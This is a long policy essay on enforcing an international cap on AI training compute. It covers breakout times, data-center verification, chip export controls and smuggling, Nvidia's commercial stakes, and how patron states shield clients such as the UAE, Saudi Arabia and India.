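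Diplomats often measure warning as breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough fissile material for a bomb after deciding to build one. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran's at around a year, so that other governments would have time to negotiate if Iran tried to build a bomb. Brundage applies the idea to AI and says nobody yet knows what the breakout time would be. He says the most dangerous activities might take months, but some important change to a system could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds.

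The breakout time for MIRI's limit is easier to calculate. This is the time from a decision to break the rule to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. If each H100 again runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, the breakout time depends on how many H100s are already in place.

| H100s in place | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kW | about 5 years |
| 290 | 0.4 MW | about 100 days |
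| 29,000 | 44 MW | about 1 day |
| 146,000 | 219 MW | about 5 hours |

The two shortest times are underestimates, because developers can't spread a small run over so many chips without wasting much of the chips' capacity. But even if the real times were several times longer, outsiders would have very little warning. Outsiders can easily find the large sites, which could break the limit within days. The small sites would need months, but outsiders may not know they exist.

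The IAEA typically inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on the kind. It chose these intervals to catch a diversion before a country could finish a weapon, but critics Baker quotes think they are already too long because of modern centrifuges. A data center that could break the rule in a few days would need constant monitoring, because monthly visits would be no use.

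Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem that better monitoring might not solve. People broadly agreed on the facts of Iran's enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Inspectors at an AI company could similarly account for every chip and still not learn that the company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed research.

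### Inspecting members and watching outsiders

Researchers who study verification are fairly optimistic about data centers whose owners cooperate. Baker concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than the ones governments had managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation would include developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the secrets on them, and setting up a limited system that governments could expand later, since all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. But Baker was considering training runs on thousands of specialized chips, so this optimism doesn't extend to a run on 290 chips.

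Harack and colleagues, who include Brundage and Aaron Scher of MIRI, judge that governments can't verify rules about data center computations today but could after about five years of serious work. The main obstacle is that companies and armies won't let foreigners read their data. Under one proposal, devices on a data center's network record a short code for all the data that passes through. The code doesn't reveal the data, but different data would produce a different code. The owner later submits the data to a neutral data center that both sides have built and inspected. Software there checks that the data matches the codes and that the computation followed the rules, and it outputs only the result.

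Because these devices sit outside the AI chips, Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them after as little as several months of focused work. They say many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of using them at scale. Mechanisms inside the chips would take years longer. Ansari assessed 20 kinds of hardware control and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters on the chip and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, were the least developed. Since nobody can make the devices tamper-proof, Ansari would accept ones that show when someone has tampered with them, which is the standard the IAEA uses.

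The choice of inspectors also matters. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. When a treaty had only two members, they inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Under one such treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked the trucks that left it. Treaties with many members used an international body about half the time, and its findings were harder to dismiss as political. Under joint suppression, the United States and China would inspect everyone else, and a Brazilian company might see their officials as less neutral than IAEA staff.

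International bodies used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with a new agency continuously monitoring power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

These methods work much less well for a country that stays outside the agreement. It wouldn't let anyone install devices on its networks or enter its buildings, so the coalition would have to rely on satellites, trade records and informants, as it now does in Iran. The coalition could treat the refusal as suspicious. The IAEA can already report a country for blocking its checks, without proof that uranium is missing, although Baker notes that it usually waits for clearer evidence. Treating refusal as suspicious would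 be reasonable for a single 44-megawatt data center in the desert. If the same rule applied to every site that drew 0.4 megawatts, it would cover hospitals, banks and universities, and a government could have good reasons for not opening all of them to American and Chinese inspectors.

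## Does the commercial value of AI chips make controls harder to keep?

Suppliers gave up little by refusing to sell nuclear equipment to Iran and North Korea, but AI chips are among the most profitable goods in the world. A government that restricts chip sales has to resist pressure from its own exporters while it tries to stop foreign projects.

### The expensive part of the Iran sanctions

The sanctions on Iran became costly for other countries when they reached ordinary trade, above all oil. Iran exported roughly 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011, when oil sold for around $110 a barrel:

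2.5 million × $110 × 365 ≈ $100 billion a year

China was willing to support a ban on centrifuge parts, which cost it almost nothing, but not to give up cheap Iranian oil. It voted for the UN sanctions, but none of them banned buying the oil. When the EU stopped buying it in 2012, European refineries had to find other suppliers, while Chinese refineries mostly carried on. The United States exempted countries from its own penalties if they cut their purchases substantially. After it left the nuclear deal in 2018, it tried to stop the trade altogether, but small private refineries in China, which did little business in dollars, kept buying. By 2023 China was taking around nine tenths of Iran's oil exports, usually at a discount.

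Like oil sanctions, a chip embargo would make cheating more profitable the better it worked. A sanctioned oil exporter has to cut its price, so buyers gain by breaking the sanctions. In a chip embargo, the coalition would be refusing to sell rather than to buy, and sellers would gain by breaking it because a project that can't buy chips legally will offer more than the normal price.

### Who gains from each sale

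Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, up from $96.2 billion the quarter before. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of the latest total. On the estimate above, Nvidia's revenue in that one quarter was more than Iran's oil exports brought in in all of 2011. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, the company's gross margin was 74.8 percent, which means it keeps about $75 of every $100 a customer pays after the cost of making the product.

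Nvidia's suppliers also gain from AI chip sales. By October Nvidia had committed to $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, more than three times the amount six months earlier. The latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts. If governments suddenly banned most AI chip sales, Nvidia would still owe money for the memory, and the memory makers would lose the customer they had expanded for.

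Lobbying costs little compared with these sums. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Jim Banks confronted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a Senate hearing in December 2026. Banks told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight one of his bills. The bill would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before they went to China, and Congress dropped it from the 2025 defense bill. If Banks's $5 million figure is right, Nvidia spent less than it now takes in every six minutes.

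Customers would object too, because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that most industries can use. A ban on selling chips to Brazil would affect its banks, hospitals and software companies as well as anyone trying to train a forbidden model. The American government is also promoting sales to many of the countries that joint suppression would restrict. Its American AI Exports Program offers allies and partners complete packages of American chips, models and software, as a former congressman notes approvingly in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

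But a chipmaker loses little by refusing to sell to one country while other customers are waiting for chips from the same factories. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year when it sold very little to China. In the latest quarter, it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips, about 2 percent of its total revenue.

How much joint suppression would cost the industry therefore depends on which version governments adopt. The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep chips from pariah states would cost Nvidia almost nothing. The MIRI agreement would cost the company far more by restricting its biggest customers. The giant cloud companies alone spent $60.1 billion on Nvidia's data center products in the quarter to October. They would still buy some chips to run existing models, but they would have much less reason to keep expanding if nobody could train a larger model.

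### American chip sales to China

Restricting sales to China alone should be much easier than that, yet the United States has repeatedly changed its policy. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay within the export limits. Three months later it reversed the decision, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales, so the government stood to earn money from the licenses it granted.

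In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration made a larger concession and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. President Trump said the government would take 25 percent of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for licensing the sales.

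By 11 May the department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips made by Nvidia and AMD. They had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, according to House records described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Even if every chip were only as fast as an H100, the approved chips would be enough for six 100-day runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at once. If each sold for about $31,000, the price of an H100 in 2025, the sales would be worth $27 billion and the government's share nearly $7 billion.

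Almost none of this money arrived. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year. The Chinese government may not have been in a hurry either, since it wants its companies to buy Huawei chips.

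Supporters of the sales also argue on security grounds that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American chips if they build on them, whereas a ban gives Huawei more customers and more money for research. Trump made a version of this point in November 2026, saying "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026). The argument is reasonable, but a company that wanted to sell chips would also make it, and the government's 25 percent share gave officials a reason to find it convincing.

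A scandal helped officials who wanted tighter controls get some of them in November 2026. Huang resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and large Nvidia customer. American intelligence officials suspected her of being a Chinese asset, and Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping China get restricted chips. Trump dismissed the suspicion and called her a businesswoman. He also pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back, which it did 11 days after he resigned.

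The scandal exposed a dispute inside the administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favored selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish. Bessent blamed Commerce for moving slowly against companies such as Megaspeed and said Commerce "has the pen," according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

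On 15 November Commerce released a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the export controls by renting advanced chips in other countries. Nvidia had lobbied against it. The department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes the wording as evidence of a split between the agencies, and Commerce does seem to have wanted to make clear that the rule was not its own idea.

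The new rule came out at an awkward time for trade, days before Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures. Under a truce reached in 2025, the United States had agreed to hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced friendly words but no breakthrough.

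Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go," according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy and that he expected no change. Nvidia had already stopped selling the H200 in China. During his trip, Trump had suggested that he would allow sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once newer chips had replaced them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*.

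Selling only older chips might preserve an American lead in a race, but it would do little to enforce a pause with a fixed limit on training, because developers can exceed the limit with older chips too. The policy is still commercially attractive, since Nvidia can sell each generation to China after its best customers have moved on. If the United States applied the same policy to third parties under joint suppression, it would steadily supply chips to the projects it was supposed to stop.

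### Smuggling

The biggest smuggling case so far involves Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun with conspiring to divert servers to China without the required licenses, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors put the value of the technology at about $2.5 billion.

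Only Sun has been convicted. He pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle and obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro isn't a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

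At the 2025 price, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s, enough for around 275 simultaneous runs at MIRI's 10^24 limit. The actual number of chips was probably lower, because the servers contained other expensive parts and some newer chips. By most accounts, Libya paid A. Q. Khan's network about $100 million for its entire nuclear program. If the prosecutors are right, this single chip case involved about 25 times as much money.

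According to the indictment, Sun also helped stage dummy servers for a visiting Commerce Department inspector in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. Officials making the visits that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would have to identify each chip as well as count the boxes.

Megaspeed's case is less clear. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and denies diverting any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, write that Commerce agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over the case in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List,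 so suppliers need a license to sell them American technology. The listing is an administrative restriction and doesn't establish that Megaspeed committed a crime.

### Closing the routes through other countries

The November rule is also meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce considers diversion likely. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, although exporters must report the sales. A data center anywhere in the world also needs a license if it uses controlled chips to provide significant computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

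The exemption makes the rule cheaper for American business. An American cloud company can still fill a data center in Malaysia with AI chips, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for permission. Washington may have good reasons to trust its own companies more, but officials in Malaysia or Brazil could easily conclude that the rule protects American market share as well as security. The United States and China would face the same suspicion if they restricted everyone else's AI projects while their own companies kept selling AI services.

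Three bills would go further. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues say a revised version would make it permanent. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. It directs American officials to negotiate with allies first, then impose the restrictions on foreign companies whether or not the allies agree. The Dutch government has a large commercial interest in those negotiations because ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year.

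The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or another safeguard against diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its software, which can report where its processors are. Nvidia quickly found at least a partial solution once Congress was angry enough, so governments should be skeptical when a seller says a control is technically impossible.

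The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the chip controls, had only about $191 million in the 2024 fiscal year for controls on every kind of export. Nvidia takes in about $1.3 billion on an average day, so three times the bureau's budget would still be less than half of one day's sales. Increasing that budget would be a cheap improvement compared with almost anything else in the proposals for joint suppression.

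### The Cold War embargo

CoCom, the Western committee that restricted trade with Communist countries, is a closer commercial precedent for AI chip controls than the sanctions on Iran. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran it from 1949 until 1994. It restricted computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools, which had many civilian buyers and which companies in member countries wanted to sell.

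CoCom's controls may have delayed the Soviet Union somewhat. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of what CoCom's record implies for the controls on China, cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the US Defense Department. He thought that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The CIA found soon afterward that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The study suggests that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy was bad at using the technology it did obtain. Countries jointly suppressing AI projects couldn't count on this, because a South Korean or French company that smuggled in a few thousand chips would know how to use them.

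Companies in CoCom's member countries also broke its rules. After Soviet submarines appeared with much quieter propellers, American investigators found in 1987 that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. Norway shared a border with the Soviet Union and had as much reason as anyone to want Soviet submarines to be easy to hear. If a Norwegian company would make that sale, companies will break an embargo more often when it targets countries nobody fears.

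The Cold War list of restricted goods kept growing, partly because civilian technology helped the Soviet military and partly because American politicians wanted to look tough. As it grew, companies lost more sales and the United States quarreled more with its allies. American chip controls have also expanded, from advanced chips to the machines that make them, and now to chip rentals. Suppliers would likewise lose more sales over time under the MIRI agreement, as its training limits came down.

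But CoCom was an embargo by one bloc against another, so it is a poor guide to a partnership between rivals. Its members accepted the lost sales partly because they all feared the same enemy. Joint suppression would have no common enemy, since the main rival would be helping to enforce the embargo and many of the targets would be friendly countries and good customers.

The committee's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was formed in 1996 and has 42 members from both sides of the Cold War, including Russia. It isn't aimed at any particular country, and each government decides for itself whether to allow a sale. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Russia has obstructed updates to the arrangement's lists and used information shared by members to gather intelligence. The United States and China could write stricter rules for themselves, but they would have to share much more sensitive information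 than Wassenaar's members do, including who was buying chips and where the chips were.

### When value helps the enforcers

The commercial value of AI chips also helps enforcers in some ways. Outside its nuclear and missile programs, Iran could do without most of the equipment on the nuclear lists. A country whose banks and hospitals depend on AI chips has much more to lose from an embargo, so enforcers could threaten one to change the country's behavior, as well as impose one to deny it chips. Chips already installed would keep running, so the pressure would build slowly. China could answer American chip restrictions by threatening to withhold minerals, but most other countries have no comparable leverage.

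The threat also has to be believable. A government that saw Washington ban the H20, allow it again and then approve nearly 880,000 better chips might reasonably wait for the next reversal. It might also offer to pay for a reversal, since the United States has shown that it will take a share of the revenue from chip sales.

Large sellers are easier to police than small ones. Khan bought parts through a network of workshops and middlemen, many of whom could disappear if investigated. Nvidia has shareholders, a large legal department and much to lose by angering a government. It stopped selling the H200 to China while the sales were still legal. However, in the Super Micro case, the alleged diversion began with people at a server maker, after Nvidia had sold the chips. A government therefore also has to police the far more numerous resellers, server makers and data centers.

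Commercial interests can favor an embargo. Senator Banks' bill would have given American companies priority over Chinese ones for scarce chips, which would have benefited any American company waiting for them. Trump said in November 2026 that he wouldn't let American companies build data centers abroad, because he wanted them built at home. Motives like these could help keep chips from third-party projects for a while. They would be less useful under the MIRI agreement, because companies that wanted the chips for themselves couldn't use them to train larger models either.

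Using this kind of leverage too freely can drive buyers to other suppliers, as happened in the satellite industry. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. The former congressman writing in Townhall voted for that law and now cites it against the three chip bills. AI chips are much harder to replace than satellite parts, so the same response would take longer. But countries can start looking for other suppliers before they face an embargo, and the restrictions on China have already given them a reason to do so.

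## What if the target is a great power's own client?

A client state depends on a great power, its patron, for security, trade or technology. Iran and North Korea had little protection when UN nuclear sanctions on them began, and Russia and China voted for every round between 2006 and 2017. Both targets later became useful enough for a great power to shield them. Russia has since ended independent monitoring of the North Korea sanctions, and Russia and China have together ended it for the Iran sanctions. Most of the most likely third-party AI projects are already useful to the United States.

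### How two panels of experts closed

The UN panel on North Korea needed a new mandate every year, and for 14 years the Security Council renewed it unanimously. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Russia's representative called the sanctions "detached from reality" and said the panel relied on newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs. The American representative said Russia vetoed the renewal because the panel had begun reporting on Russian violations, and South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. The American explanation is easier to believe, because Russia was by then getting munitions and missiles from North Korea for its war in Ukraine.

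The veto left the sanctions in force. They have no end date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. Russia had tried to change this by proposing that all the sanctions expire after a year. The panel's mandate expired unless the Council voted to renew it, so one veto was enough to end the panel.

Eleven countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, in October 2024. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes it as a voluntary group of the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and five European countries. The old panel had included Russian and Chinese experts, which made its findings harder to dismiss as one side's accusations. But the new team doesn't need Russia's consent to publish, and in its first report, in May 2025, it accused both Russia and North Korea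 of flagrant violations.

The team's second report, in October 2025, covered North Korean hacking, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The third, in September 2026, covered North Koreans working abroad, whom the Council had ordered every government to send home by 2019. The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 are still abroad, including 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, according to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*. That leaves only about 600 to 1,280 in all the other suspected countries combined. The estimates come from the eleven governments and from public sources, so they deserve some caution. But if they are even roughly right, nearly all the violations of this ban are in two countries that voted for it.

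The Iran deal's snapback clause was a better defense against vetoes. In September 2025, two attempts to keep the old sanctions lifted failed in the Security Council. The second got four votes in favor, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan, and nine against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. UN officials hold that the sanctions returned on 27 September.

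Russia and China deny that snapback restored the sanctions. They argue that the United States caused the crisis by leaving the deal in 2018, and Russia adds that Britain, France and Germany lost the right to use snapback by breaking their own commitments. Both also say that the resolution containing the snapback clause expired on 18 October 2025. That argument depends on the others, because a valid snapback would have restored the sanctions three weeks before that date. Britain, France and Germany have the better legal case because they never left the deal. But this has had limited effect, since a sanction that China considers void doesn't stop a Chinese company from trading.

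Snapback also revived a committee to oversee the sanctions and the authority for a panel of experts, but both needed people to staff them. In March 2026 the American representative complained that Russia and China were blocking the appointment of a committee chair. By June the committee's regular report was held up too, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Russia and China couldn't stop the Council from meeting to discuss the problem, because vetoes don't apply to procedural votes. They lost one such vote 11 to 2 in March and another by the same margin in June.

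Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the Secretary-General had proposed members for the panel, but the Council, which must approve them by consensus, never did, so the panel never had any members. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favor, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the request. The mandate expired nine days later.

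The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, then announced that the United States would organize an independent panel with other countries, much as it had for North Korea. He didn't explain how it would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. In November the G7 governments promised to keep applying the sanctions. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026) reports that Iran told the UN on 2 December that even the Secretary-General's reports on the matter had no legal basis.

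A patron can therefore protect a client without publicly defending the client's weapons program. It can vote for the sanctions, keep trading, and then block the people who would report the trade. This is politically easier than vetoing the sanctions, because the patron can argue about procedure and the quality of the evidence instead of about whether Iran should have a bomb.

The MIRI agreement would be vulnerable to the same tactic, because its Executive Council acts only by consensus. Making the inspectors' mandate permanent could prevent one member from letting it lapse. But the Iran panel had a mandate for a year and did no work, because two governments wouldn't agree on who should serve.

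### When patrons stopped their clients

The United States has pressed several of its own allies not to build nuclear weapons. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) examines West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969. He argues that to keep an ally from building nuclear weapons, a patron may need to threaten to abandon it as well as promise to defend it, whereas a common theory holds that the promise can be enough. West Germany was easy to threaten because it faced the Soviet army and relied on American troops. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

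On this view, a client is most likely to hold back if it can't manage without its patron and believes the patron might leave. The threat has to be conditional, because an ally that expects to be abandoned whatever it does has a better reason to want a bomb.

South Korea reacted in both ways. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons program. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, American officials warned that the whole security relationship was at stake and held up financing for a nuclear power plant it wanted. South Korea canceled the purchase in January 1976. Taiwan gave up its program after a deputy director of its nuclear research institute, a longtime CIA informant, left for the United States in January 1988. American officials then made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have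 supplied its plutonium.

The Soviet Union was at least as strict with its allies. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that it suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact, and he calls the arrangements on both sides transactional because a country got protection in exchange for giving up the bomb.

The United States treated Israel differently. President Kennedy pressed it to accept American visits to its reactor at Dimona, but by 1969 Israel had a bomb. By most accounts, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir then reached a private understanding that the United States would stop pressing as long as Israel neither tested a weapon nor announced one.

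American policy on Pakistan's nuclear program changed with the war in Afghanistan. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 it agreed on a $3.2 billion aid package. A 1985 law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and successive presidents did so until 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Pakistan's program had advanced throughout, so the change in American policy is hard to explain except by Pakistan's declining usefulness.

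The centrifuge designs that Khan sold to Iran and North Korea came from Pakistan's nuclear program, which the United States had decided to tolerate. A tolerated AI project could spread its work far more easily, by publishing its model weights.

These cases suggest that a client's dependence gives its patron the means to stop it, but not the motive. Washington would have found West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan harder to manage if they had their own bombs, and it gave up little by stopping them. Stopping Pakistan might have meant losing the war in Afghanistan.

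### The likeliest targets are American partners

The United States had already cut most of its trade with Iran and North Korea before the UN sanctions. It therefore lost little by pressing for further sanctions, but it also had little trade left to threaten and needed Europe and Asia to help. With most third-party AI projects, it could do great damage on its own because its companies supply the chips, but the targets would be its customers, investors and military partners.

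The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case. Its leading AI company, G42, is chaired by the country's national security adviser. During a visit by President Trump in May 2025, the two governments announced a campus of data centers in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank joined G42 in planning the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42. If a GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, those chips could perform in 100 days:

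35,000 × 2.5 × 3.42 × 10^21 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

G42 could use that to train a model 300 times over MIRI's limit, or 300 models at the limit.

The United States gets a lot in return. The Emirates has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years, and it hosts American forces. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, so selling it chips has drawn it away from China. If Washington cut off G42, China could win it back, unless China were also sincerely enforcing the ban.

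American companies were to operate much of the Abu Dhabi campus, so the US government could probably halt their part by ordering them to stop. It never had that kind of control over a plant in Iran. It would have less control over chips that G42 owned outright. In November 2026, Trump said he wanted American companies to build their data centers at home. That is hard to reconcile with the Abu Dhabi plan, but he was talking about investment and jobs rather than the danger of what anyone might train there.

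Saudi Arabia's Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, is in a similar position. It got the same allowance of 35,000 chips in November 2025, when it announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's xAI. Saudi Arabia had promised the United States $600 billion in investment that May and raised the figure to nearly $1 trillion in November. Both Gulf states have strong reason to listen to Washington because they lie within range of Iranian missiles. But the United States also wants their help against Iran, which is a strong reason for it to avoid quarreling with them over data centers.

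France's Mistral would be harder to stop. It buys its chips from Nvidia, which is also a shareholder, and announced plans in 2025 for a data center with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI estimates Mistral used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train its Large 2 model, released in 2024, which is 20 times MIRI's limit. The United States gains less from Mistral than from the Gulf projects, since Mistral competes with American developers and markets itself to European governments as an alternative to them. American officials might therefore welcome restrictions on it.

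But France is not a great power's client in the way the Emirates is. It has its own nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council, and its armed forces have agreed to use Mistral's models. A chip embargo would also depend on ASML, which has been Mistral's largest shareholder since September 2025. The coalition would have to ask ASML to help cut off chips to a company it partly owns.

In South Korea, too, the likely targets are tied to the suppliers. In August 2025 the government picked five teams to build national AI models, one of them led by SK Telecom. Two months later Nvidia announced plans to provide more than 260,000 chips to the government and several Korean companies, including SK Telecom's parent group. That group also controls the memory maker SK Hynix. In Japan, a SoftBank subsidiary trains Japanese-language models on Nvidia chips, and SoftBank is one of the biggest investors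 in OpenAI. The United States could press either government hard, since both rely on American troops, but it would be using a military alliance to close down companies that supply and invest in its own industry.

Israel has a smaller project, a national supercomputer that the cloud company Nebius agreed in 2025 to build with Nvidia chips and government support. The United States gains mainly from Israeli engineers. Nvidia, which bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox in 2020, employs thousands of them, and they work on the systems that connect its chips. Israel's nuclear program at Dimona showed that Washington can ignore an Israeli program if Israel keeps quiet about it, and Israel could keep quiet about an AI model more easily than about a bomb.

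India is a partner of the United States but not an ally under any treaty. Its government rents out tens of thousands of chips, most of them American, at subsidized prices. In 2025 it chose a start-up called Sarvam to build a national model and promised it 4,096 H100s. A run at MIRI's limit takes 29,200 chip-days:

29,200 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 7 days

India's nuclear history suggests that it could wait out American pressure. The United States imposed sanctions after India's nuclear tests in 1998 and lifted most of them within about three years. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, although India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington wanted, and still wants, India as a counterweight to China.

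China has fewer clients with big AI projects, so the United States would at first give up much more under a joint ban. China would lose possible customers for Huawei's chips, and it would have to deal with its partner Russia, where the state-controlled bank Sberbank develops large models. China can't order Russia about, and Russia has a UN Security Council veto and thousands of nuclear weapons. In the Gulf, though, China would mostly be agreeing to stop projects that strengthen the United States. It might readily accept such a deal, which is a reason for American officials to hesitate.

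### Forbidden work in a client's data center

A patron could also use a client to break the rules. If the United States and China had both stopped training larger models, either could let a friendly country get chips, send it engineers, and claim not to know what it was training. The client would run the data center and take the blame if anyone found it.

Germany also developed banned weapons abroad after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles forbade it to have tanks, military aircraft or submarines. In the 1920s it trained pilots and tested aircraft at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and tested tanks near Kazan. German shipyards secretly founded a Dutch company that designed submarines and had them built in Spain and Finland. When Germany openly rearmed in the 1930s, it already had designs and trained crews.

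The nuclear sanctions had less of this problem, because a great power with its own arsenal had little use for a bomb in a client's hands. It couldn't easily take the bomb back, and the client could use it to ignore its patron. A patron could get the whole benefit of a client's AI model by copying it. At ten gigabits a second, a one-terabyte file of weights takes:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds

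That is about 13 minutes, after which the patron would have the model at home and could delete the client's copy.

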